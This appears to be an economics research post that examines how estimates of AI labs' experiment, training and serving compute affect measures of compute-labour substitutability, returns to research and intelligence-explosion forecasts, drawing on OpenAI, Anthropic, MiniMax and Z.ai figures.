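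The commenter also wondered what OpenAI had used its $3 billion of training compute for, since it was enough for 50 models the size of GPT-4, and suspected that much of it went to experiments. Denain and Wu published evidence in March 2026 that supports this suspicion. Wu also co-wrote the 2025 study, and the new evidence showed how far off that study's one-third assumption was.

Wu gave a short reply to the objection, and Whitfill wrote it out. Suppose true research compute is q times the recorded figure. Then

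ln(recorded research compute ÷ headcount) = constant − ln q + σ × ln(wage ÷ compute price)

If q is the same in every year, ln q becomes part of the constant and the slope is still sigma, even if the error is 30-fold or 150-fold. q can also vary, as long as it doesn't vary with the price ratio. Whitfill added that the objection should still make people less certain of the estimates, because nobody outside the labs really knows how they separate research from training.

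The reply is correct, but its condition is a demanding one. Suppose that ln q rises by d for each unit rise in ln(wage ÷ compute price). Substituting this into the equation gives

estimated σ = true σ − d

Here is an example with invented numbers. A lab starts with 100 researchers, 300 units of compute for final runs and 100 units for experiments, so one third is exactly right and q is 1. Ten years later wages have risen 100-fold relative to the price of compute. The lab has 1,000 researchers and uses 300,000 units for final runs. The study's method records 100,000 units of research compute, or 100 per researcher, up from 1. A 100-fold increase in compute per researcher for a 100-fold increase in the price ratio gives an estimated sigma of 1. The true sigma depends on what the lab did with its experiments, which the method never observes:

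| In the later year | Experiments keep pace with final runs | Experiments grow ten times faster | Experiments grow ten times slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| True experiment compute, units | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| True compute per researcher, units | 100 | 1,000 | 10 |
| q | 1 | 10 | 0.1 |
| d | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| True sigma | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Estimated sigma | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Identical records are compatible with substitutes and with complements.

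The same formula gives the drift needed for the true sigma to equal 1 in the actual study. For near-frontier experiments, d is the slope with training compute held fixed.

| Version | Estimated sigma | d needed for a true sigma of 1 | Change in q per tenfold rise in the price ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw compute | 2.58 | −1.58 | Falls 38-fold |
| Raw compute, from 2020 on | 1.49 | −0.49 | Falls threefold |
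| Near-frontier experiments | −0.10 | 1.10 | Rises 13-fold |

The main raw-compute estimate could hold even if q drifted a good deal. A threefold fall in q would overturn the estimate from 2020 on, and that is much more plausible than the drift needed to overturn the main estimate. Leaving A out of the 0.89 estimate causes the same kind of error, because algorithmic efficiency rises along with the price ratio that contains it. In the rough calculation above, d is about 0.65, and adding it to 0.89 gives about 1.55.

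Compute got cheaper relative to wages over most of the decade, so nearly any trend in q would produce a non-zero d. Forethought argues that final runs grew faster than the supply of chips, which suggests that q fell. If so, both estimates are too high. OpenAI's recent history suggests that q rose. If its final runs cost the same in total in 2025 as in 2024, Epoch AI's estimate of growth in development compute implies that q nearly doubled. That change came just after the study's data end, but it shows that q can change quickly.

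There is also reason to expect q to change with prices, since sigma describes how a lab changes its mix of experiments and researchers when one of them gets cheaper. If q is constant, the lab buys experiments only in step with its final runs, regardless of prices. The constant-error defence therefore assumes part of what the regression is meant to estimate.

x could cause a similar drift, because labs have probably become better since 2014 at predicting the behaviour of large models from small runs, which would make x rise. If the true sigma were 0.5 and ln x rose one for one with the price ratio (at a given size of training run), the near-frontier version would give an estimate of zero.

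### Caveats, and a preference for complements

Whitfill and Wu acknowledge most of these weaknesses. They say that it isn't obvious which version is right, that parts of the data are unreliable, and that their sample is small, with four labs over a limited number of years. Much of the variation comes from labs scaling up their training runs over time. They treat all researchers as equally good and assume that sigma never changes. They also assume that AI did none of the research before 2025, which they consider borderline for 2024.

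Causation could also run in the wrong direction. If researchers become more productive, their wages may rise and they may use more compute, even if no lab is replacing staff with chips. To address this, Whitfill and Wu used the general level of skilled wages near each lab to predict the price ratio, and got similar results. But for near-frontier experiments, local wages predict the price ratio only weakly once training compute is in the regression (an F-statistic of 9.9, where economists usually want at least 10). The method also doesn't correct the problem with measuring research compute, which still biases the estimate if q and local wages both trend upwards.

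A commenter who doubted that the labs' spending matches their returns said that the costs of growing very fast or discounts on bulk purchases of chips could bias sigma. Whitfill also agreed with this point about bias, and suggested adding the previous year's headcount as a control, which might remove some of it.

In the forum version, Whitfill and Wu said that if they had to choose, they would pick the near-frontier experiments version, and that compute could therefore be a major bottleneck to an intelligence explosion. They also said the evidence hadn't changed their minds by a huge amount. The later paper doesn't state a preference. It notes that the raw-compute version has better data, but it also gives an argument for the near-frontier version. If raw compute were the right input, controlling for training compute shouldn't change the estimate of sigma, but doing so changes it from 2.58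 to −0.10.

That test would be informative if research compute were measured separately, but here it is training compute divided by three, so it looks unusually high in any year when a lab trained an unusually large model. The control would pick up those swings and could change the estimate of sigma even if the raw-compute version were right. In a footnote to the forum version, the researchers called the logic "far from airtight", for the more general reason that an extra control can make things worse when both models are wrong.

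Later writers have cited the study mainly as part of the case for a compute bottleneck. *Modeling a constant compute automated AI R&D process* groups it with earlier arguments by Epoch and by Forethought's Tom Davidson, which use the same kind of production function, and compares that approach with a different model of research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites it for the possibility that experiment compute strongly complements research labour and could hold back progress, but its own model leaves out experiments and uses compute only to run AI researchers.

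## Two forecasts that need a figure for experiment compute

Anyone forecasting AI research needs to know how fast experiment compute grows, or what share of a lab's chips it uses, but lacks the same data that Whitfill and Wu lacked. In a 2025 essay, Anson Ho of Epoch AI and Parker Whitfill used OpenAI's compute spending to calculate whether AI research could become self-accelerating. The compute forecast for AI 2027, a 2025 scenario in which AI systems take over AI research by 2027, includes a guess at how a leading lab divides its chips.

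### Ho and Whitfill's returns to research

Ho and Whitfill wanted to estimate the returns to research, meaning the number of times software efficiency doubles when research input doubles. Software is twice as efficient if a model of the same quality takes half the compute to train. If AI systems do all the research, progress accelerates when returns are above 1, because each round of improvements speeds up the next, and gradually dies out when they are below 1.

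Their model is Whitfill and Wu's equation with 1 − φ renamed β, so a larger β means that new ideas get harder to find more quickly:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × F(K, L)^λ

They assume that software efficiency A has grown at a constant rate. Research input F must then have grown just fast enough to offset the rising difficulty, so β times the growth of A equals λ times the growth of F. Rearranging gives the returns:

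returns = λ ÷ β = growth of A ÷ (w × growth of K + (1 − w) × growth of L)

The weight w is the percentage by which F rises when compute K rises by 1 percent. The growth rates are in natural logarithms, so a rate of 1.3 means growing about 3.7-fold each year.

| Input | Value | Yearly growth | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute growth | 1.3 | 3.7 times | OpenAI's annual compute spending |
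| Labour growth | 0.85 | 2.3 times | OpenAI's staff counts |
| Software progress | 1.1 | 3 times | Earlier estimates of how fast training gets more efficient |
| Weight of compute | 0.67 | | Compute's share of OpenAI's research spending in 2024 |

The weight comes from an economic argument that a lab in a competitive market buys compute until the last dollar spent on it adds as much research as the last dollar spent on staff. The weight of compute then equals its share of research spending. OpenAI's 2024 budget had $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute, so compute's share was 59 percent. Ho and Whitfill also calculated the share by counting only research staff, including their stock pay, and using a broader measure of research spending. This gave about 75 percent, and they averaged the two figures.

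The inputs give

1.1 ÷ (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

which is just below the threshold. But a software-only explosion has to happen on a fixed stock of chips, with only the number of AI researchers growing. If sigma is exactly 1, research input then grows only a third as fast as labour does, and the returns fall to a third as well:

(1 − 0.67) × 0.96 ≈ 0.32

Ho and Whitfill also measured research input by counting published papers, which requires no data on any lab's compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports that this method gives returns of 1.89 for language models, with a range from 1.07 to 3.21. Applying the compute weight, which comes from one year of one company's budget, cuts the estimate to 0.63 and the top of the range to 1.07. An explosion would then be unlikely rather than likely.

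Sigma could matter even more than the weight. The lower of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of sigma is near zero, and at that value fixed compute would prevent an explosion no matter how high the returns were.

### One formula, three measures of compute

In Ho and Whitfill's equation, K is experiment compute, but they call it training compute when they introduce the method. The growth rate of 1.3, however, comes from "OpenAI's annual compute spend", which is probably a total. Epoch AI's *New AI Companies Data Hub* (2025) describes compute spending as covering research, training and inference, and the database behind it records yearly expenses rather than the upfront cost of data centres. Ho and Whitfill don't print the series they used, but 1.3 almost certainly includes the growth of serving compute.

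The weight is based on a much narrower measure, the amortised $1 billion that OpenAI's investor documents called research. That figure leaves out the trial runs recorded as training.

A compute series can exclude the compute used to serve customers. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) built one for OpenAI from Epoch's data and the company's Form 990s, the annual returns that American nonprofits file with the IRS. The series measures development compute, which combines training and experiments, and it appears to grow exponentially. It would grow at the same rate as experiment compute only if final training runs took a constant share of the total.

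Total compute can stand in for experiment compute if experiments take a constant share of it, because the formula uses only the growth rate. But if OpenAI used nearly all its compute for development in 2022, before ChatGPT had many users, and 74 percent in 2024, the annual growth rate of development compute was about 1.15, compared with 1.3 for total compute. Using the lower rate raises the returns from 0.96 to 1.05, crossing the threshold.

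Falling prices have the opposite effect, because research depends on how many operations the experiments use rather than their cost, and a dollar buys more operations every year. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), the supplement that sets out AI 2027's assumptions about chips, projects that computing power per dollar will improve by a factor of about 1.4 a year. If OpenAI's costs followed that trend, spending growth of 1.3 means that its compute grew at about 1.64.

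### How far the result moves

The next table keeps every input except compute growth at Ho and Whitfill's values.

| Measure of compute growth | Yearly growth | Returns | Returns with compute fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill's figure | 3.7 times | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| The same, adjusted for falling prices | 5.1 times | 0.80 | 0.27 |
| Anthropic's total compute spending | 4 times | 0.91 | 0.30 |
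| OpenAI's capacity in watts, 2023–2025 | 3 times | 1.08 | 0.36 |
| OpenAI's development spending, 2024–2025 | 1.8 to 2.4 times | 1.6 to 1.3 | 0.54 to 0.42 |

The Anthropic rate is the current one in Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. OpenAI's capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, and Epoch AI gives 1.9 gigawatts for 2025. Newer chips do more work per watt, so the number of operations probably more than tripled each year. The last row compares $5 billion of development compute in 2024 with $9 billion to $12 billion in 2025. This row is the closest to what the formula needs, but one year's growth is a poor match for a rate of software progress averaged over several years.

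The returns exceed 1 whenever compute grows less than about 3.4 times a year, so the first estimate of 0.96 is very weak evidence of which side of the threshold OpenAI was on. The estimate also depends on staff growth. Ho and Whitfill's calculation uses growth of 2.3 times a year, but they say in a footnote that AI companies almost double their headcount each year. A doubling would raise the returns to 1.00.

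The weight has a different effect:

| 2024 compute and staff costs used for the weight | Weight of compute | Returns | Returns with compute fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion of research compute, $0.7 billion of salaries | 0.59 | 0.99 | 0.41 |
| Ho and Whitfill's average | 0.67 | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| $2 billion of research compute before amortisation, $0.7 billion of salaries | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.24 |
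| $4.5 billion of experiment compute, $0.7 billion of salaries | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.12 |
| $4.5 billion of experiment compute, $2.8 billion of other research costs | 0.62 | 0.98 | 0.37 |

The $4.5 billion is Epoch AI's $5 billion figure for development compute minus about $500 million for final training runs. The last row compares it with everything else in OpenAI's audited research and development expenses for 2024, including data, so it gives the lowest weight consistent with this compute figure.

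Changing the weight barely affects the returns, because compute and staff grew at fairly similar rates, so their average stays about the same. But when compute is held fixed, changing the weight changes the result by a factor of more than three. Underestimating experiment compute makes an explosion look more likely than it should, because it gives too much weight to the researchers that AI could replace.

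Other companies' budgets suggest that 0.67 is roughly right. Epoch AI's breakdown of spending implies weights of 0.59 for Anthropic in 2025 (from press estimates), 0.72 for Z.ai and 0.75 for MiniMax. These weights are based on all development compute and all staff. Including final training runs raises them, while including salespeople and managers lowers them.

The returns with fixed compute are well below 1 in every row of both tables. So if sigma is 1, Ho and Whitfill's pessimistic result holds for any plausible error in the split, at least with their figure for software progress. That figure would have to be about three times as large to change the result, which would mean a roughly 30-fold efficiency gain every year. Ho and Whitfill thought the true returns might be higher, because OpenAI also draws on academic research, where staff and compute probably grow more slowly, and including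 academia would lower the growth of research input. They mainly concluded that the data were too poor to settle the matter, and that labs or researchers should run experiments, such as giving research teams compute budgets of random size and comparing the results.

### AI 2027's guess about a leading lab

Dean needed the split for several years ahead. His forecast assumes that the leading lab resembles OpenAI, which he thought used an average of 250,000 H100 chips in 2024. It also assumes that the lab will have the equivalent of 15 million H100s by the end of 2027, which he divides among six uses. He says he had little evidence for this part and calls it "a best guess not an informed forecast".

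| Percent of the lab's compute | 2024 | 2026 | End of 2027 | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40 | 40 | 20 | Roughly, from estimates for released models |
| Synthetic data | 20 | 20 | 22 | No |
| Research experiments | 4 | 6 | 35 | No, only together with other development |
| Research automation | 1 | 4 | 6 | Very roughly, at Anthropic |
| External deployment | 33 | 28 | 13 | Yes, from company accounts |
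| Monitoring | 2 | 2 | 4 | No |

For training, Dean describes one large pre-training run on 100,000 chips for four months, plus reinforcement learning on 100,000 chips for two and a half months. Together these use 650,000 chip-months, which is only 22 percent of the 3 million that 250,000 chips provide in a year. That doesn't match his 40 percent for training, although he considers the two consistent. Dean doesn't say how the other 18 percentage points are used. They could be further training runs, but they could just as well be the trial runs and experiments that make up most of OpenAI's development compute, according to Epoch's figures.

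His 20 percent for synthetic data comes from a worked example. A lab could use 50,000 chips for a year to generate 5 trillion tokens with a large model (reported in the press as Orion) and 500 trillion with the smaller GPT-4o. If it kept about one in 16 of GPT-4o's tokens after checking and filtering, it would have 35 trillion good tokens for post-training. The example shows how much data such a budget could produce, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI set aside that much compute.

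Dean gives almost no evidence for the 4 percent on experiments. He assumes an average of 10,000 chips and points out that this is enough for a range of small and large tests. He uses $5.4 billion for OpenAI's 2024 compute costs, and 4 percent of that is $216 million. OpenAI's investor documents list about five times as much for research, even after amortisation.

Research automation means running AI models that do research. For 2024 Dean assumes this takes 1,000 chips, or 0.4 percent of the total. He checks this by calculating that it would give each of 1,000 employees about 16 minutes of model output a day. For deployment, he starts from a February 2024 remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company generated 100 billion words a day. Allowing for growth and for the long answers of reasoning models, he estimates that the models read and wrote about 2 trillion tokens a day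 over the year, which 75,000 chips could plausibly handle at 10 percent utilisation. For monitoring, he assumes that a model using a tenth as much compute checks half of all the tokens, so he divides the shares for deployment and research automation by 20.

The large changes come in 2027, once AI systems in the scenario can do most research work. Dean expects the lab to stop starting large pre-training runs and to delay releasing its best models, because they are worth more to its own research than to customers. The shares of compute for training and deployment therefore shrink, while the share for experiments grows to 35 percent because compute is now scarcer than researchers. He keeps research automation at 6 percent, since running more AI researchers would leave too few chips to test their ideas.

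If the lab is dividing its chips sensibly when it gives 35 percent of its compute to experiments and 6 percent to AI researchers, the implied weight on experiments is about 0.85 (ignoring the cost of human staff). With Ho and Whitfill's weight of 0.67 and a sigma of 1, the lab would instead give experiments about 27 percent and AI researchers about 14 percent.

### Checking the shares against the accounts

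Companies' accounts divide compute into much broader categories than Dean does. His first four uses would all normally fall under research and development, and deployment would mostly fall under cost of revenue. Using those two categories, his guess for 2024 is good. He puts 65 percent into the first four uses, and estimates for OpenAI range from 65 to 74 percent, depending on how much of its cost of revenue was compute.

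He expected deployment to take 30 percent in 2025, but serving appears to have taken about 38 percent of OpenAI's bill from Microsoft. He forecast 28 percent for 2026, which is close to the share Anthropic spent on paying customers in the first half of that year. That share was at most 27 percent, though including free users could raise it to as much as 34 percent.

Dean's figures for total spending were too low. His table of shares puts the lab's compute spending at $12.5 billion in 2025 and $30 billion in 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion in 2026, triple the previous year's amount, according to Epoch AI. That implies about $17 billion in 2025. A separate cost projection in Dean's forecast was closer, at $16 billion for 2025 and $40 billion for 2026.

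In Dean's forecast, training runs make up 62 percent of development compute for 2024 if research automation is left out, and synthetic data and experiments make up the rest. On Epoch's figures, final training runs took about 10 percent. Part of the difference comes from definitions. Dean's training runs can include attempts at a model that the lab never releases, which count as experiment compute when that figure is calculated by subtracting final runs from the total. But even the two runs he describes would have cost about $1.2 billion at his prices, more than twice Epoch's midpoint for all of OpenAI's final runs.

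The low starting point makes the growth he predicts much larger. Experiment compute grows 525-fold, from 10,000 chips in 2024 to 35 percent of 15 million at the end of 2027, while the lab's total compute grows 60-fold. If the unexplained 18 percentage points of training also went to experiments, the starting share was 22 percent and experiment compute grows only about 95-fold. Subtracting Dean's 20 percent for synthetic data from Epoch's estimate leaves up to 46 percent of OpenAI's 2024 compute for experiments, failed runs and unreleased models. Experiments might have been most of that, so 35 percent could be a decline in their share.

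A forecaster who accepted Dean's compute shares would therefore expect a lab to gain a lot by moving chips from training to experiments. According to Epoch's figures, much of that shift had already happened by 2024.

### A fixed percentage in the AI Futures Model

AI 2027's original forecast of when AI would automate coding treated labour as the only input to software progress, so it didn't use Dean's experiment shares. Its successor, the AI Futures Model, adds experiment compute as an input. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reports that this change alone pushed the predicted date back by about a year. Slower projected growth in the leading lab's compute and staff added about another year. The median date for a superhuman coder moved from early 2027 to the end of 2031, and these two changes account for about two of those five years.

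The model derives experiment compute from a projection of the leading lab's total compute rather than measuring it separately. It assigns fixed percentages to training, experiments and running automated coders, according to a reader who summarised the model after meeting its developers. It then combines experiment compute with coding labour to calculate how many experiments the lab can complete. The median setting for sigma is about 0.87, which makes compute and labour slight complements. Both also have diminishing returns, so doubling experiment compute counts as only a 57 percent increase before the model combines it with labour.

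An error in today's percentage probably has a limited effect on the forecast, since the model relies on judgments about changes from today's level, such as how much research would slow down with a tenth of the experiment compute. A change in the percentage over time would matter more. If experiments went from 4 to 35 percent of compute, as in Dean's forecast for the same project, the model would understate the compute term by a factor of about four by the end of 2027, because it holds the share fixed.

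The reader who summarised the model had earlier asked why it doesn't let the lab choose the best split. One of the developers replied that they had considered it but gave it low priority, because they thought other things would affect the results more. It was also unclear what the best split would mean. A lab that only wanted the strongest possible model at the end of the year would use all its chips for experiments at first and then switch them all to training, which no lab does. As a simpler test, he suggested calculating how many extra experiment chips would make up for losing one chip that runs AI coders. With an ideal split the answer would always be one, and he bet that in the model it wasn't.

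*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* leaves how a lab divides compute among its roles to future research. Its model leaves out experiments, so it measures past growth in research input by staff alone. It sets that growth rate at 0.86, based partly on Ho and Whitfill's 0.85. Dividing its efficiency growth rate of 0.92 by 0.86 gives returns of 1.07. In its simulations, an explosion requires both high enough returns and AI that takes over new research tasks fast enough, and 49 percent of draws meet both conditions.

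Including experiment compute in past research input would lower that estimate of returns. With Ho and Whitfill's weight and growth rates, research input grew at 1.15, the top of the range that the simulations allow, and the returns fall to 0.80. If experiment compute were also held fixed, with a sigma of 1, the returns would fall to 0.27.

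## How a wrong split changes the answer on researchers versus compute

Whitfill and Wu, Ho and Whitfill, and Dean each used a different figure for experiment compute because companies publish different parts of their compute bills.

| Company and period | Source | Separate figures for | No separate figures for | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | Investor documents, through the press | "Training", "research" and serving | Final runs and experiments | How OpenAI tells research from training |
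| OpenAI, 2025 | Leaked audited accounts | Microsoft's bill, by expense line | Staff and compute within research and development | Compute from other suppliers |
| MiniMax, to September 2025 | Hong Kong prospectus | Development, serving and research staff | Final runs and experiments | The cost of one video model |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | Hong Kong prospectus | Outside compute for development, and serving | The company's own machines, final runs | How much research ran on those machines |
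| Anthropic, 2025 and 2026 | US prospectus | All compute, and the cost of serving paying customers | Final runs, experiments and internal use | How Anthropic divides its shared chips |

None of the five sources gives the cost of final training runs, so every figure for experiments depends on an outside estimate.

### OpenAI's labour share in 2024

OpenAI reportedly paid $700 million in salaries in 2024. Its labour share depends on which compute goes into the sum:

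| Compute counted | Billions of dollars | Labour share | Research output with ten times the researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All compute | 7 | 9% | 1.2 times |
| Development compute | 5 | 12% | 1.3 times |
| Experiment compute | 4.5 | 13% | 1.4 times |
| The line OpenAI called research | 1 | 41% | 2.6 times |

Inferring returns from spending shares requires further assumptions, mainly that the lab minimises its costs, pays prices that don't depend on how much it buys, and buys the staff and compute only for research. The right-hand column uses these assumptions, with sigma set to 1 and compute held fixed.

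Wrongly including serving and final runs would lower the labour share only from 13 to 9 percent, because the $700 million for labour is small next to any of the three larger compute figures. Using the $1 billion that OpenAI called research changes the share much more, by raising it. Undoing the amortisation, which Epoch guesses is over two years, raises that figure to $2 billion and lowers the labour share to 26 percent.

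The labour share is below half in every row, so on these assumptions compute was the binding input whichever compute line is right. But salaries leave out stock, which makes up much of the pay at AI labs. Whitfill and Wu assume that salary is 40 percent of total pay, which would put OpenAI's staff cost at $1.75 billion. Labour's share would then be 28 percent if compute means the experiments line and 64 percent if it means the narrower research line. An analyst who corrected the staff cost but kept the narrower line would therefore conclude that researchers were the binding input instead of compute.

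The choice of compute line matters less at the two Chinese companies. The next table combines Epoch AI's figures for all staff ($48 million at MiniMax and $72 million at Z.ai) with Denain and Wu's shares for final runs.

| Compute counted | MiniMax | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|
| All compute | 21% | 27% |
| Development compute | 25% | 28% |
| Experiment compute | 30% | 31% |

OpenAI's largest compute figure is seven times its smallest, compared with 1.6 times at MiniMax and 1.2 times at Z.ai. The ranges are smaller at the two Chinese companies because neither published a line item as narrow as OpenAI's $1 billion, and because Z.ai spent very little on serving. Without the $1 billion item, OpenAI's labour shares would vary about as much, in proportion, as MiniMax's.

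Counting only the $35 million MiniMax spent on research staff lowers the labour share of its development spending from 25 to 20 percent. Excluding final training runs raises the share by about the same amount.

Anthropic's research payroll isn't public, but its accounts give an upper limit. Its operating expenses for 2025 were $12.65 billion, of which $7.33 billion was compute, according to Business Standard. That leaves $5.3 billion for staff and everything else. Epoch's earlier estimate from press reports left only $2.9 billion, possibly because the press figures came from a measure of losses that often leaves out stock pay. With $4.1 billion of development compute, the correction raises the highest possible labour share from 41 to 56 percent, even though the press figure for compute was nearly right.

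### A guess about returns

One reader of Whitfill and Wu's study on the Effective Altruism Forum guessed that Anthropic's research output would rise 1.5-fold with twice the researchers and 1.18-fold with twice the chips. In logarithms, the first gain is about 2.5 times the second, so if sigma were 1 and Anthropic minimised its costs, it would spend about 2.5 times as much on researchers as on research compute. The reader thought it actually spent about 0.28 times as much, roughly a ninth of the predicted ratio.

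Whitfill answered that the best available figures were OpenAI's $700 million of salaries and $1 billion of research compute, a ratio of 0.7. With that ratio, the gap between returns and spending shrinks to less than four. But it grows again with a broader measure of compute:

| OpenAI compute counted, 2024 | Staff cost ÷ compute cost | Gap if researchers return 2.5 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Research line, $1 billion | 0.70 | 4-fold |
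| Research before amortisation, $2 billion | 0.35 | 7-fold |
| Experiments, $4.5 billion | 0.16 | 16-fold |
| Development, $5 billion | 0.14 | 18-fold |

A 16-fold gap would mean the last dollar OpenAI spent on researchers bought 16 times as much research as the last dollar it spent on experiments. It is hard to see why a lab in that position wouldn't move money from experiments to researchers. The 2.5 figure is one person's guess about a different lab, so it may be wrong.

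The reader instead suspected, for several reasons, that spending was a poor guide to returns. Staff are paid mostly in equity, which had become hundreds of times more valuable since 2017. Much of what it takes to add a researcher may be the time colleagues spend training and managing them. Deals such as Amazon's $4 billion investment in Anthropic may supply compute at a price that differs from the market's. Labs may also buy chips to earn revenue, or stockpile them for when AI can do the research.

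Stock pay alone accounts for a good part of the gap. If salary is 40 percent of pay, the gap falls from 16-fold to about 6-fold for experiment compute, and from 4-fold to 1.4-fold for the narrower research line, which leaves little to explain. Experiment compute is closer to what the theory calls for, and its remaining gap would require researchers to cost six times their full pay, or the guess about returns to be far off.

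Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that even if a lab doesn't minimise its costs exactly, its spending still reflects what its managers believe about the value of each input. If so, such a gap is a disagreement between the reader and the managers, who know more about their lab's research than the reader does but may also be chasing revenue.

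Researchers can also estimate returns directly, without budget data. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022) does this with 151 computer vision models published between 2012 and 2021. It relates each model's performance to the compute used and to the skill of the researchers who made it, estimated from their publication records. It concludes that a competitive firm doing such research would be roughly five times as capital-intensive as American science and engineering research, where equipment and software typically account for 3 to 20 percent of spending.

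This approach requires no assumption about how labs spend money until the last step, when Besiroglu and colleagues convert the returns into spending shares. It may miss some experiments because the compute figures cover models that appeared in publications. That would not change the estimated returns if unpublished runs were a constant multiple of published ones. The larger doubt is whether we can learn much about language models at a frontier lab from academic vision models of that decade.

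### Errors of level and errors of trend

A level error makes the compute figure too high or too low by the same factor every year. Suppose final runs always take 10 percent of a lab's development compute, and an analyst counts all the development compute as experiments. The figure for experiment compute is then 11 percent too high each year, which makes the labour share too low. The growth rate of experiment compute is still correct, and so is any estimate of sigma that relies on changes over time. This is why Whitfill and Wu could defend a figure that was perhaps 150 times too small, provided that the factor stayed the same.

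In an error of trend, the factor by which an estimate is off changes over time. Using Anthropic's total compute as a stand-in for its research compute is one example, since Tom's Hardware estimates that the total grew 3.8-fold in a year while compute outside serving grew 4.9-fold.

That difference can change the answer on sigma. Anthropic's headcount grew about 2.7-fold in the year to September 2026, according to Financial Express. Compute spending per employee therefore rose by about 42 percent using total compute, or 83 percent using only compute outside serving. Suppose that compute prices had stayed the same while wages rose by 60 percent (an invented figure). Then

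sigma from total compute = ln 1.42 ÷ ln 1.6 ≈ 0.75

sigma from compute outside serving = ln 1.83 ÷ ln 1.6 ≈ 1.3

Compute and researchers are complements under the first result and substitutes under the second. One year of data from one lab is far too little to estimate sigma, and both measures include final runs.

The same error changes Ho and Whitfill's estimate of returns to research less. With Anthropic's staff growth and Ho and Whitfill's values for everything else, returns would be 0.89 using total compute and 0.79 using compute outside serving. Their formula depends on an average of compute growth and staff growth, whereas sigma depends on the difference between them. When both grow quickly, a modest error in one can be a large fraction of that difference.

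Price changes can produce a false trend even if the split is correct. Anthropic spent 4.3 times as much on compute in the first nine months of 2026 as in the same period a year earlier. That was a faster rise than in the first half alone, partly because Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term capacity in the third quarter. Spending rose 77 percent from the second quarter to the third, but chip-hours would have risen only about 32 percent if the short-term capacity cost twice as much per chip-hour as the rest and Anthropic had used none of it before July.

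Estimating a lab's development compute from its released models can give the wrong trend. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's, while its development compute grew.

Labs' internal use of AI may be creating a new error in estimated trends. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI wrote in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI didn't give the starting share. If it was 0.1 percent, it is now 10 percent, and experiment compute is about 10 percent lower than an outsider would estimate, because that tenth is running AI programmers. The error in labour would be larger, because a count of human staff would leave out the AI programmers, whose compute had grown more than 100-fold.

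### The direction of each bias

Over most of the past decade, compute got cheaper relative to wages. In such a period, overestimating the growth of compute makes sigma too high, and overestimating the growth of staff makes it too low. The four common mistakes then work as follows:

| Mistake | Labour share | Estimated sigma |
|---|---|---|
| Counting serving as research compute | Too low | Too high if serving grows faster than experiments, too low if it grows more slowly |
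| Counting final runs as experiments | Too low | Too high if final runs grow faster than experiments, too low if they grow more slowly |
| Using released models as a proxy for experiments | Too high if experiments cost more than final runs | The same as for counting final runs, but the error is larger |
| Counting product staff as researchers | Too high | Too low if product staff grow faster than researchers, too high if they grow more slowly |

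Anthropic's serving compute grew more slowly than the rest, so including it would make sigma too low. Including OpenAI's would probably make sigma too high for the period after ChatGPT launched in late 2022, because its serving compute must have grown from very little. A study that pooled the two labs could therefore contain errors in both directions.

The released-model proxy has the largest effect on the labour share. OpenAI spent about $500 million on final training runs in 2024 and $700 million on salaries, so the proxy puts labour's share at 58 percent. On the assumptions above, researchers would look like the binding input. Replacing the cost of final runs with the $4.5 billion spent on experiments lowers labour's share to 13 percent.

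Product staff matter more as a lab grows into a business. The $700 million presumably covers everyone on OpenAI's payroll. If half of it went to people who did no research, the labour share against experiment compute would be 7 percent instead of 13. The figure also leaves out stock pay, which lowers the share, probably by more than including non-research staff raises it. Correcting both errors gives about 16 percent, which is close to the original 13 only because the errors largely offset each other.

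As with Ho and Whitfill's weight, an error in the labour share leads to an error in forecasts if sigma is 1 and the supply of chips is fixed. A forecaster who counts serving as research compute will underestimate the chance of a software-only explosion, and one who uses the training compute of released models, or OpenAI's research line, will overestimate it.

### Compute with two purposes

A final training run can also be an experiment, although all of this assumes that each chip-hour has a single purpose. Engineers learn from the run how their design behaves at full size and may use what they learn in the next model. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that pre-training methods have improved about 2.5-fold a year at the scale of frontier models and only 1.5-fold at small scale. If so, some improvements show their full value only in large runs, and final runs are the largest that most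 labs make.

Suppose OpenAI would have trained GPT-4.5 for commercial reasons alone. Its researchers then got the lessons from the run at no extra cost, and counting the run as research would overstate what OpenAI chose to spend on research. A labour share depends on what a lab chooses to buy, so leaving the run out seems better when calculating one. But leaving it out would understate what the researchers had to learn from, so there is a good case for including at least part of it when measuring the growth of research input.

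Counting final training runs as research compute makes little difference to the labour share at OpenAI, which is 12 percent with them and 13 percent without. At MiniMax the figures are 25 and 30 percent. It has a larger effect on the number of near-frontier experiments, which quadruples at Whitfill and Wu's ratio of one third if the final run counts as an experiment.

Serving can also contribute to research, because a lab can learn from customers' requests where its AI fails and may be able to train on some of the conversations. In one version of the model by Cunningham and colleagues, better AI raises economic output, which yields more data and pays for more chips, and both improve the next AI. Part of the spending on serving is then an investment in later AI models, but no company has published figures showing how large a part.

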